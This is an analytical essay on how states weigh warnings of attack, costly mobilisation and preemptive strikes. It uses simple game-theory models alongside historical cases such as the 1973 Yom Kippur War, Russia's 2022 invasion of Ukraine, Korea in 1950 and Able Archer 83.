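In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in May. The director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought it unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger more seriously, and the army raised its readiness, brought forward the creation of new units and stayed on alert until August. This cost millions of dollars, and no attack came. Afterwards Zeira's judgment looked better than Elazar's, although the preparations may have discouraged Egypt from attacking.

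According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, Zeira's repeated assurances led the prime minister, Golda Meir, and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, to count on the 48 hours' notice that Israel's plan required. The war began at about two in the afternoon of 6 October, so Israel would have had to start mobilising by the afternoon of the 4th to be ready. That same day, Egypt was sending its own reservists home.

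Some Israeli officers wanted to act sooner, including Elazar's deputy, Israel Tal. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War* reports that Tal told Elazar a needless call-up would waste money and spoil people's holidays, but failing to mobilise before a real attack would be a disaster. This reasoning is close to State A's calculation, and with State A's figures it holds only if at least one in ten such alarms is real. But Egypt held exercises every year, so Tal needed to show why this one was different. Otherwise, by the same argument, Israel would have mobilised every autumn.

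Elazar accepted part of the case. On 5 October he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, even though Zeira still rated the chance of war as extremely low. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, credits him with a clear approach to risk but finds that he and Dayan underestimated how hard it would be for the regular army to hold the enemy until the reserves arrived. Better intelligence about Egypt would not have corrected that error. In State A's terms, they underestimated the value of a call-up. If State A thought its call-up would save only 5 points instead of 25, it would need a 50 per cent chance of attack to justify keeping the reserves mobilised for ten days.

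At 3.50 on the morning of 6 October, Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. An Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, had told him that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* reports that Marwan put the chance at 99 per cent, leaving 1 per cent in case the Egyptian president changed his mind. It also reports that shortly after eight, Elazar asked Meir for an extensive call-up and an air strike on Syria, while Dayan wanted a smaller call-up and no strike.

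Meir sided with Elazar on the call-up because Israel needed to be in the best possible position if war came. Other accounts describe the mobilisation she approved as partial, probably because Elazar had wanted a full one at five that morning. The call-up began about five hours after the warning arrived, and the first reservists were just reaching their bases when the war broke out, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. Marwan had said the attack would come in the evening, and the cabinet was planning for six o'clock. Meir had just told her ministers that the attack might come at four o'clock instead when the sirens sounded.

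Meir refused the strike for political reasons. Israel would need American weapons and diplomatic support within days, and Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had long advised Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel be accused of starting a war. She told the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first, though doing so would make things "much easier for us". Kissinger passed this assurance on to the Soviet Union and Egypt, then told an Israeli diplomat that it was now a commitment.

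Under State A's formula, at a 99 per cent chance of attack, striking first is better if it reduces the loss from war by even one point. Meir's refusal therefore makes sense only if she expected the American reaction to cancel nearly all the military benefit. INSS notes that the decision made things harder for the regular army. The United States later flew in large quantities of arms, but nobody can show that it would have refused them if Israel had struck first. A call-up on the 4th would have raised no such problem. Some officials feared that a full mobilisation might escalate the crisis, but it would have been much easier to defend in Washington than an air raid.

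### Ukraine in 2021 and 2022

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced their withdrawal but left much of their heavy equipment behind. By early November, some 90,000 Russian troops were near the border again. The build-up was easy to monitor, but American intelligence had difficulty determining President Putin's intentions, according to The Intercept (2022). By October, the White House had realised that it probably faced an enormous crisis. OPB's *Path to war in Ukraine was laid in months of plans, warnings* (2022) reports that American officials then began sharing specifics with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, European governments and eventually the public.

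The public disclosures were unusually detailed. In early December, American officials described Russian plans for an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. In January, Britain named a politician Russia was considering to lead a puppet government. In early February, the United States accused Russia of planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, from the British defence institute RUSI, considers this an innovative use of intelligence but questions how effective it was. Critics had mocked the repeated warnings as false alarms. The disclosures did not stop the invasion, but they probably made Russia's pretexts less believable and helped allies agree on sanctions quickly.

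They also had a cost for Ukraine. On 28 January Zelensky told foreign journalists that describing an invasion as imminent or certain was hurting the economy (Kossov, 2022, *Zelensky calls on other countries, media to not cause fear*). He said Ukraine needed $4.5 billion in extra help to calm fears of war, according to the Kyiv Post. The currency was falling, and petrol prices had risen more than 15 per cent in four weeks. Ukrainian intelligence saw the same troop movements as the Americans but interpreted them as psychological pressure.

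Zelensky defended himself the following August to the Washington Post's Khurshudyan in *An interview with Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky*. He said that if he had told people in October to save money and store food, Ukraine would have lost $7 billion a month, people would have fled, and Russia would have taken the country in three days. He also complained that allies who warned him had not sent the heavy weapons he asked for. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported that the interview drew a wave of criticism inside Ukraine, including from people who said they would have chosen differently had they known what was coming.

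Zelensky's figure looks high for the effect of a warning alone. Losing $7 billion a month for nearly five months comes to about $34 billion, roughly a sixth of Ukraine's annual output. That monthly figure is also the top of the range he gave for losses after the full-scale invasion had begun, when the country was under bombardment. Ukraine also suffered some economic damage without a public alarm. By Zelensky's account, people withdrew tens of billions of dollars in deposits that winter because of what they read in the news. Nobody can test his claim that a public alarm would have lost the war, but his argument concerns what to tell households, and it is a much weaker reason for delaying military steps that they would hardly have noticed.

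Ukraine called up its reservists very late. Zelensky announced the call-up on the evening of 22 February, less than two days before Russia invaded. Ukrinform's *Zelensky signs decree on conscription of reservists* reports him saying that Ukraine needed to replenish its army quickly. RFE/RL's *Ukraine Broadens State Of Emergency, Calls Up Military Reservists* also reports that he did not order a general mobilisation. He signed one after the invasion, to run over 90 days, according to DW's *Ukraine president orders general mobilization* (2022).

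Some forces needed much more notice than others. Low pay had driven many soldiers out of the army since 2014, so Ukraine had a large pool of reservists with recent experience who could be useful within days. The Territorial Defence Forces, made up largely of local volunteers, were less prepared. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting*, a RUSI report by Zabrodskyi and three colleagues, explains that Ukraine unified them only in January 2022 because the army had found it hard to justify the cost of a large force with little immediate use. They had just over a month to set up a chain of command and hand out radios, so in many cases they were an impediment at first, though they became valuable later.

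Ukraine did better with dispersal. According to RUSI, it moved its arsenals, aircraft and air defences before the first missiles landed and so escaped the worst of the opening strikes, while Russia hit 75 per cent of the fixed defence sites within 48 hours. The dispersal required no announcement and caused no run on the banks. But Russian deception had drawn attention away from the capital, and north of Kyiv Russian troops outnumbered the defenders by twelve to one. Massed fire from two artillery brigades blunted the advance. These findings come from Ukrainian General Staff data, much of it still secret, and RUSI describes its report as testimony.

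An earlier call-up might have put more troops north of Kyiv. It might also have shown Russian planners that Ukraine could raise more than the 40,000 additional troops they expected. They might then have called off the invasion or attacked with a better plan. The late call-up may have helped Ukraine by leaving Russia overconfident, though Zelensky could hardly have relied on that.

### What governments could have done sooner

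The Soviet Union, Israel and Ukraine all had weeks or months of warning that an attack was possible, but they ordered their main call-up either in the last two days before the attack or after it had begun. Their leaders were waiting for the enemy's intentions to become clear, and by then too little time was left to complete mobilisation. For Israel and Ukraine, an earlier alarm that had ended without war also made the later one easier to discount.

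These cases do not show that governments should always mobilise early, because they are famous for having ended in war. A government that had also fully mobilised in May 1973 or in the spring of 2021 would have spent heavily and might have had less public support when the real attack came. Stalin also drew a lesson from July 1914 that was wrong for June 1941. Jervis remarks that if scholars still cannot agree about 1914 after a century, it is not surprising that leaders at the time failed to understand one another.

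Hindsight is less of a problem for precautions that would have been worth taking even if no attack had come. Stalin could have dispersed his aircraft and let border troops occupy their defences in early June. Israel could have recalled some of its reserve tank crews under the pretext of training at the start of October, and could have tested beforehand whether its regular troops would hold for two days. Ukraine could have given its territorial units commanders and radios in 2021, and placed more artillery around Kyiv. None of these steps required certainty about the enemy's plans or would have made it much easier to invade anybody.

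July 1914 is the hardest case for this advice. On 26 July, Russia began measures that stopped short of mobilisation. Its leaders could regard them as a sensible precaution because their army was slow to mobilise. German observers reported the activity within days, and some mistook it for the start of mobilisation.

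## How the rival reads precautions and signals

State A's precautions can raise the chance of an attack, which State A has so far treated as a fixed quantity for its analysts to estimate. When State B's analysts see State A call up reserves and disperse aircraft, they must judge whether State A is about to attack. If they decide that it is, State B may strike even though it had planned only an exercise.

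### Reciprocal fear

The American economist Thomas Schelling first analysed this problem in a 1958 RAND paper. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In such a loop of reciprocal fear, each side's fear of being struck gives the other a reason to strike.

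The table shows State A's losses when State B can choose as well. State B faces the same losses with the roles reversed.

| | State B strikes | State B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **State A strikes** | 85 | 70 |
| **State A waits** | 100 | 0 |

If both strike at once, neither gets the full benefit of surprise, so each loses 85. Let q be the probability that State B strikes. State A's expected loss is 85q + 70(1 − q) if it strikes and 100q if it waits, so striking is better only if q is above 70/85, or about 82 per cent. This threshold is higher than the earlier 70 per cent because striking at the same time as State B saves State A only 15 points instead of 30.

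As long as each side thinks the other is less than 82 per cent likely to strike, both wait and neither loses anything. But if each were certain the other would strike, each would be right to strike too, and they would each lose 85 in a war neither wanted.

If a surprise attack would destroy almost all of a waiting rival's forces and the attacker would lose only 10, the threshold falls to 10/25, or 40 per cent. Both sides still prefer peace to any war, even one they start and win, but each will now wait only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will wait.

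Schelling wanted to know whether fear could build on itself between two leaders who calculate correctly. In his first model it could not. The danger either stayed at the initial chance of an attack by accident or through madness, or jumped straight to certain war. If both sides know that each has a 5 per cent chance of attacking in this way, the risk is too low to justify a strike at either threshold. Both leaders can work this out, so they have nothing further to fear. If State B's chance were 45 per cent and the threshold 40, State A would strike, and State B, foreseeing this, would strike too.

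Fear can build gradually if both sides rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that thinks an attack more likely will demand less evidence before it retaliates, which makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm, such as a flock of seagulls. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. Suppose each side starts with a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake and adds to that half of the other side's current chance. Both settle at 2 per cent. If they add nine tenths instead, they settle at 10 per cent, and if they add all of it, they never settle. In Schelling's model, the chances settle only if the proportions the two sides add have a product of less than one.

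Schelling therefore suggests that State A may benefit if State B has better radar, and might even pay for it. State A may also benefit from visibly giving up some of its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compares the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Schelling also warns that some improvements to warning systems would tempt both sides to make those systems more sensitive. An agreement to react more slowly would be hard to verify, because neither side can observe how long the other's leaders would wait to be sure.

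### Why more weapons can make peace easier or harder

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a state would gain by attacking a rival that intends to stay peaceful, while the preemptive motive is what it would gain by striking instead of waiting when the rival is going to strike.

If both sides know exactly what peace is worth to each other, only the predatory motive matters. Peace is then possible in both versions of State A's game, because State A would lose either 70 or 10 by attacking a peaceful State B. But if they judge their situation even slightly differently, peace can last only if that loss is larger than the loss avoided by striking at the same time as the rival. This is true in the first version, where 70 is larger than 15, but not in the second, where 10 is smaller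 than 15, so both sides attack. When both sides face equal losses, the condition is equivalent to a threshold above 50 per cent.

The 50 per cent comes from a chain of reasoning. Suppose the value of peace varies, and each government has a very good but slightly inaccurate reading of it. At the lowest readings, a government would attack whatever its rival did. A government whose reading is just above that level can't tell whether its rival's is slightly higher or lower than its own, so it sees about an even chance of being attacked. If its threshold for attacking is 40 per cent, it attacks too. A government with a slightly higher reading then faces the same even chance, and the reasoning repeats at higher readings until peace is valuable enough to raise the threshold to 50 per cent. The same reasoning holds when readings are more accurate, because each government still has to guess whether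 its rival's reading is low enough to make it attack.

This explains how weapons can deter an attack or provoke one. In the invented figures below, both sides have the same weapons, and every kind of war gets worse from one row to the next.

| Weapons on both sides | Striking a waiting rival | Both strike | Being struck | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light weapons | 20 | 25 | 30 | 80% |
| Weapons that mostly hurt the side caught waiting | 25 | 45 | 80 | 42% |
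| Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike | 95 | 97 | 100 | 97% |

The weapons in the middle row make an attack less tempting to a greedy state but more tempting to a frightened one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest semi-automatic guns in civil wars as an example. They also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace, provided the weaker side keeps enough weapons to make attacking it unattractive. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side would gain little by launching one.

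The model leaves out bargaining and takes each side's weapons as given, so it can't predict whether a particular crisis will end in war. But it shows that State A can't judge a new weapon only by how much it would hurt State B. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) uses a bargaining game to reach the related conclusion that one side's aggression makes the other more aggressive if conflict does little damage and moving first gives a large advantage. Otherwise, a tough stance may make the rival back down.

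### The security dilemma

States can come to fear each other long before either considers a strike. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) uses the term "security dilemma" for the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but the same navy could blockade Germany and seize its colonies. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain concluded that the fleet could only be for attack.

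Governments can overlook how their own precautions affect a rival. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway toward the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It considered the cases in which only Britain built one, only Russia did, or both did. It recommended building and did not mention the possibility that neither would.

Jervis argues that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024) disputes the usual view that an advantage for the attacker always leaves states worse off. More directly useful to State A is Jervis's point that a state that can survive a surprise attack need not act on the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor on the Continent to show its intentions,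 while Austria interfered in its neighbours' affairs because it was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait.

Even purely protective equipment can alarm a rival. When the United States began deploying missile defences in 2002, it argued that they threatened nobody. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, point out that such defences protect their owner from retaliation as well as from attack. They reduce the owner's fear of a surprise attack at the start of a war, but they also make every later stage of a war it started less painful. In the paper's model, the second effect usually outweighs the first if governments care enough about the future.

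An alliance that defends its members only against unprovoked attacks avoids this drawback, because an aggressor gets no help. But the allies must be able to tell who struck first.

### Reiter's count of preemptive wars

Preemptive wars have been rare, despite the danger of fear. The count of three that RAND reports comes from Dan Reiter's article "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth" (1995). He examined about 70 wars between states since 1816, from a standard list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker believed it would soon be attacked. This excludes preventive wars and surprise attacks for gain. Only 1914, Korea and 1967 qualified, and he found other important motives in all three.

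Besides the diplomacy mentioned earlier, Reiter pointed to the political damage of striking first, which may drive away allies a state needs for the war. This fits Israel's choice not to strike first in 1973 well.

The count depends heavily on how a historian judges motives. Governments that go to war nearly always believe they are acting defensively, as an essay from the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, notes. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies 29 per cent of 79 major wars since Napoleon as pre-emptive or preventive, but the share ranges from 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. These figures don't refute Reiter, because they combine two motives that he separates.

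A first-strike advantage can also help cause a war without being its main cause, an effect that Reiter's count leaves out. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war is costly, so there is usually a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, first-strike advantages are rarely large enough to rule out every such settlement. Smaller advantages still leave fewer settlements, which makes other kinds of war more likely.

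The low count also includes only wars, not frightening crises that ended without one. If leaders avoided war because they protected their forces and talked to each other, the count partly reflects how well those precautions worked. State A can take some comfort from the count only if it takes similar precautions.

### China in Korea, 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. By the end of September, American-led United Nations forces had driven it back to the 38th parallel, the old dividing line. Just after midnight on 3 October, Zhou Enlai, China's premier, summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, and told him that China would intervene if American troops crossed the parallel. China and the United States had no diplomatic relations, so India passed on the message. American officials considered Panikkar too sympathetic to the Chinese communists and thought the warning was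 a bluff, and American troops crossed the parallel within a week.

Chinese leaders gave more weight to the American army advancing toward Manchuria, the centre of China's heavy industry, than to Washington's repeated assurances that it had no hostile intentions toward China. President Truman had already sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in June, and American aircraft had mistakenly strafed a Chinese airfield near the Korean border in August.

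Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu river into Korea in strength on 19 October, moving at night and hiding by day. They attacked South Korean and American units in late October, then broke off the fighting in early November. *This Isn't the Surprise You Were Expecting* (Cancian, 2018) recounts that the United States picked up many signs of Chinese intervention, but General MacArthur's staff were convinced that intervening would be irrational. On 24 November MacArthur launched an offensive that he expected to end the war. The Chinese attacked in great force the next day, drove his troops out of North Korea and took Seoul in January.

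China warned the United States in words, then hid the troops that would have made the warning believable. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* quotes Schelling's remark that an early and conspicuous entry might have persuaded the UN command to stop. Slantchev argues that a state that reveals its strength to make a threat credible also helps its enemy prepare. If China expected to have to fight anyway, surprise was more useful to it than deterrence.

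Historians disagree about whether China's intervention in Korea was preemptive. Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) describes a government that feared for its territory and intervened reluctantly. Chen Jian, using Chinese sources released later, argued in *China's Road to the Korean War* (1994) that Mao also wanted to advance revolution in Asia and was inclined to fight before the Americans crossed the 38th parallel. If Chen is right, China might have intervened even if the Americans had stopped there. Reiter's classification is still defensible because both accounts include fear of an attack on China, but the case is less clear than his list suggests.

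### Israel and Egypt, 1967

The crisis of 1967 began on 13 May, when the Soviet Union gave Egypt a false report that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. Egypt's chief of staff flew to Damascus and found no evidence of this, but President Nasser had already begun sending troops into the Sinai desert, next to Israel. He then told the UN peacekeepers there to leave. On the night of 22 May he announced that he was closing the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, a step Israel had long said it would treat as an act of war.

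Nasser may have meant his moves before the 1967 war to deter an attack on Syria and restore his standing among Arab governments. Israelis saw an army on their border and called up their reserves. The call-up protected Israel but shortened the time it could wait, because its economy could not do without those men for long.

President Johnson told Israel's foreign minister, Abba Eban, on 26 May that American intelligence agencies did not think an Egyptian attack was imminent and expected Israel to win if one came. According to the historian Michael Oren, Egypt's military chief had prepared an attack for the next day, and Nasser cancelled it after a Soviet warning. Israel's cabinet split evenly on whether to go to war and decided to wait. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt. The cabinet voted for war on 4 June, three days before Egypt's vice-president was due in Washington for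 talks.

Early on 5 June Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed about 300 planes, most of them on the ground. Israel won the war in six days. Both countries kept their aircraft on a few bases, where a surprise attack could destroy them, so their situation was close to the second version of State A's game.

Some of the Israelis involved later cast doubt on whether the 1967 attack was preemptive. Yitzhak Rabin, the chief of staff at the time, said in 1968 that he did not believe Nasser had wanted war. Menachem Begin, who was in the cabinet that voted for the attack, said in 1982 that the Egyptian build-up had not proved that Nasser was about to attack and that Israel had decided to attack him. Fear of losing the chance to strike first was clearly one of Israel's motives, but so were the closed straits and the cost of keeping the reserves mobilised, which by June left Israel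 little time to use them, whatever Nasser intended.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

A government that wants to prevent a war has to convince its rival that it would fight if attacked. Announcing this proves little, because a bluffing government would say the same. The government needs a costly signal, which is a statement or act with drawbacks large enough to deter a state with other intentions from imitating it.

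In "Signaling Foreign Policy Interests" (1997), Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it pays for the signal immediately, whatever happens later. It ties its hands when it sets itself up to suffer a penalty only if it backs down, usually because voters would punish a leader who broke a public promise.

Suppose State B threatens to seize a disputed port. State A would lose 20 by giving up the port and 30 by fighting for it, so it would give it up. If State A makes a show of force that adds 2.5 to both losses, they become 22.5 and 32.5, and it would still give up the port. State B may infer that State A cares about the port, but State A can still retreat. Suppose State A's president instead swears on television to defend the port, and breaking the promise would add a loss of 15. State A would then lose 35 by giving up the port and 30 by fighting, so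 it would fight. If State B believes this and leaves the port alone, State A loses nothing by making the promise.

In Fearon's models, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely if the rival presses on. They also never bluff, so a leader who has sent either signal fights if challenged. Fearon recognised that this fits badly with real crises, in which leaders do bluff.

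Slantchev's "Military Coercion in Interstate Crises" (2005) argues that moving troops has two effects. State A pays for the move whatever happens, and fighting becomes more attractive because the troops make State A more likely to win. If tanks near the port cut State A's loss from fighting from 30 to 18, it would defend the port even without having promised to. In Slantchev's model, some states bluff with such moves. He also finds that peace may require larger deployments than the ones that precede a war.

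Other signals work by creating a danger that neither side fully controls. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. A government that is unwilling to start a nuclear war deliberately can still send troops into a confrontation that might escalate beyond its control. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* uses this idea in a model where conventional forces affect both the local balance of power and the risk of nuclear war. A state that makes such a threat in a crisis deliberately raises the chance of the accident its rival fears.

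### When resolve looks like an attack

State B wants to know whether State A would fight if attacked and whether State A is about to attack. The same troop movement often makes both more likely.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that State B initially sees a 50 per cent chance that State A would give in, a 40 per cent chance that it would fight only if attacked, and a 10 per cent chance that it is about to attack. State B thinks these three kinds of State A would call up reserves with probabilities of 10, 80 and 100 per cent respectively. In the same order, the probabilities are 5, 30 and 90 per cent for moving tanks and bridging equipment forward, and 10, 60 and 5 per cent for mining the roads on State A's side of the border. State B updates its beliefs as it did for the field hospitals.

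| What State B sees | State A would give in | State A would fight only if attacked | State A is about to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| A call-up | 11% | 68% | 21% |
| A call-up, then tanks and bridging equipment moved forward | 1% | 51% | 48% |
| Mined roads and no other change | 17% | 81% | 2% |

As State A wanted, the call-up raises State B's estimate of the chance that State A would fight to 89 per cent, but it also doubles State B's estimate of the chance that an attack is coming. Moving the tanks adds only about 10 points to State B's belief in State A's resolve and raises the apparent chance of an attack to 48 per cent. At that level, State B strikes if its threshold is 40 per cent but still waits if it is 82. The mines show nearly as much resolve as the call-up and make State A look much less likely to attack.

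State A's generals may miss how the rival reads their tanks because they know their own intentions. They see the tanks only as proof that they are serious. Nasser may also have deployed his divisions in 1967 to show that he was serious.

### Reassurance and private channels

Reassurance works best when a state gives up something it would need mainly for an attack. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with assault troops and river-crossing equipment. The Soviet Union would have needed all of these to invade West Germany, but could spare them more easily if it planned only to defend itself. The withdrawal was therefore better evidence of peaceful intent than another promise would have been.

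Openness can have a similar effect. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, but Moscow refused. Schelling valued the idea because a government that plans no surprise attack has good reason to let its rival see that it plans none. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, an essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) argues that a state can make this kind of cooperation with a potential enemy part of its own military policy. In 1986 European countries, the United States and Canada agreed in Stockholm to announce exercises of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead and to invite observers to the larger ones. If State B had given such notice and invited observers, State A's analysts would have had much less to disagree about.

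Privacy makes compromise easier but threats less convincing, because a leader loses little by abandoning a position that nobody else knows about. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles in Turkey would be removed within months, provided Moscow kept the arrangement secret. A public offer might have angered NATO allies and American voters.

Messages in that crisis sometimes took many hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, in 1963 and used it heavily during the 1967 war. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, on 8 June, Johnson told the Soviet premier that American carrier aircraft were heading toward the ship to investigate. Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft could then compare their course with the explanation.

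A message about intentions is hard to check. In October 2020 American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, and told him that none was coming. Some politicians later accused Milley of exceeding his authority, but he replied that he had been trying to prevent a misunderstanding and that defence officials knew about the call. Li had no way to verify the assurance, and a country planning a surprise attack might have made the same call. Still, it gave him an innocent explanation to compare with what American forces did next.

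A hotline is useful only if someone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. A government that refuses calls to show anger loses a way to explain its movements when its rival is most worried about them.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. It came two months after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. The staff moved through the stages of alert on paper and used new message formats, which Soviet intelligence could partly monitor.

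In an unusual reaction to the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, some aircraft appear to have been loaded with nuclear weapons, and much of the Soviet air force stopped routine flying. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said Moscow had sent its stations an urgent message wrongly reporting an alert at American bases. At Ramstein in West Germany, Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence chief, saw signs of the Soviet activity and advised against raising the alert in response. The exercise ended on schedule.

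In 1990 a board that advised the US president on intelligence concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger". The board considered Perroots's decision fortunate but poorly informed. Nate Jones, who obtained many of the documents and published them in *Able Archer 83* (2016), also thinks the danger was real.

The historian Simon Miles disagrees. In "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), he used records from the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to argue that its intelligence services knew they were watching an exercise and that Soviet leaders never prepared to strike first. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had also judged that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, though some of the evidence emerged only later.

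There is good evidence that some Soviet units and intelligence officers were alarmed. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that the Politburo considered an attack, so Miles is probably right that war was not close. But Perroots did not know that. If he had advised matching the Soviet alert, Soviet officers would have seen NATO practise a nuclear launch while real American aircraft prepared to fly. They would have had better reason to doubt that NATO was only holding an exercise.

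### What would a frightened rival conclude?

State A can ask this question about each precaution before taking it. It should imagine a State B that already suspects an attack, because a relaxed State B would ignore most precautions.

| Precaution | What a frightened State B might conclude | A less alarming version |
|---|---|---|
| More reconnaissance flights | State A is choosing targets | Use satellites, or keep to the usual routes |
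| Dispersing aircraft | State A expects a war, perhaps one it will start | Disperse them without loading bombs |
| A general call-up | State A will attack once it is complete | Call up air-defence crews and engineers first |
| Moving tanks forward | State A means to cross the border | Keep the bridging equipment far to the rear |
| Moving leaders into bunkers | State A expects retaliation for something | Move the deputies and keep the president in public view |
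| Jamming State B's radar | The first bombers are on their way | Don't do it unless an attack has begun |
| An ultimatum with a deadline | State B must act before the deadline | Say what State A will do if attacked, and give no date |

For each step, State A should ask how much more likely an attacker would be to take it than a frightened defender, and whether it threatens forces State B would need for retaliation. Even dispersing aircraft may look threatening to State B if every war plan it has seen begins that way. State A should also consider the steps together, since four modest precautions on one morning may look like parts of a single plan.

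A step that alarms State B may still be worth taking. When the chance of attack was 42 per cent, the full call-up was worthwhile unless it had more than about an 18 per cent chance of provoking a peaceful State B. The test helps State A's generals better estimate the risk of provocation, which they would otherwise tend to put near zero.

State A's planners are poorly placed to judge how their precautions look to State B, because they know what the precautions are for. State A could ask an officer who has not seen the plans to write the next day's briefing for State B's president, using only what State B can observe. If the officer concludes that State A will attack on a particular day, State A should change the plan or explain it to State B before that day.

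## Striking a suspected weapons programme

State A could at least photograph State B's columns. Suppose instead that it suspects State B of secretly building a nuclear weapon. No attack is near, and any weapon is at least a year away. Bombing the suspected sites would therefore be prevention, and the programme might not exist.

Suppose State A loses 100 if State B gets the weapon, and 20 if State A bombs the sites, whether or not there is a programme. Suppose also, for now, that bombing ends any programme for good. By the earlier formula, State A should strike if the chance of a programme is above 20 per cent. The figure of 100 is a forecast, because it depends on what State B would do with the weapon. Of the countries that have built nuclear weapons, only the United States has used them in war.

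### The Caroline test

In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada, seized the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying Canadian rebels, set it on fire and let it drift toward the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was instant and overwhelming, "leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this formula, the Caroline test, to decide whether an attack is imminent enough to justify striking first. Some governments take the stricter view that Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", rules out even a preemptive strike. The International Court of Justice has never decided the point, according to the Law Gazette.

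A strike on a suspected weapons programme fails the Caroline test, since State A has months to deliberate. Some lawyers would therefore ask instead whether a state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, proposed this test in 2003 and applied it to Israel's attack on Iran in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). In his version, the rival must be able to attack and committed to attacking, and the defender must be about to lose its chance to act. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and unlawful without the Security Council's approval.

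Iran had no nuclear weapon when Israel attacked in June 2025. Schmitt argued that Iran could still count as able to attack if it was likely to get one soon, because it could assemble a bomb in secret and store it out of reach underground. He took Iranian leaders' repeated calls for Israel's destruction as evidence of intent. He still thought reasonable lawyers could disagree, partly because Iran and the United States had talks scheduled for two days after the attack.

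Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) objects that "soon" might mean a week or a year. It also points out that, under the test, a state with weaker bombs would lose its chance earlier and so could lawfully strike earlier. At most four states have claimed a right to strike on this basis: the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel. The 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement have rejected any widening of Article 51.

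The critics are right about the current law. The last-chance test reflects a real military problem, because State A may be unable to destroy a weapon once it is under a mountain. But a shrinking opportunity to strike is not evidence that State B has a weapons programme, and a government in a hurry may fail to check whether one exists.

### Searching and finding nothing

State A's analysts put the chance of a programme at 30 per cent. They then arrange a search that would find a real programme 60 per cent of the time and would never report one that wasn't there. The search finds nothing.

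Of 100 states like State B, 30 would have a programme. The search would find 18 of these and miss 12. The other 70 would have no programme, so 82 states in total would have a clean result. State B is now one of those 82, and the chance that it has a programme has fallen to 12 in 82, or about 15 per cent. State A would have struck before the search but should now hold off.

| Chance that the search would find a real programme | Chance of a programme after finding nothing |
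|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

When a search finds nothing, how much State A should relax depends on where its searchers could go and what they could have seen there. Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, liked to say before the Iraq war that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but that is true only in the top row of the table.

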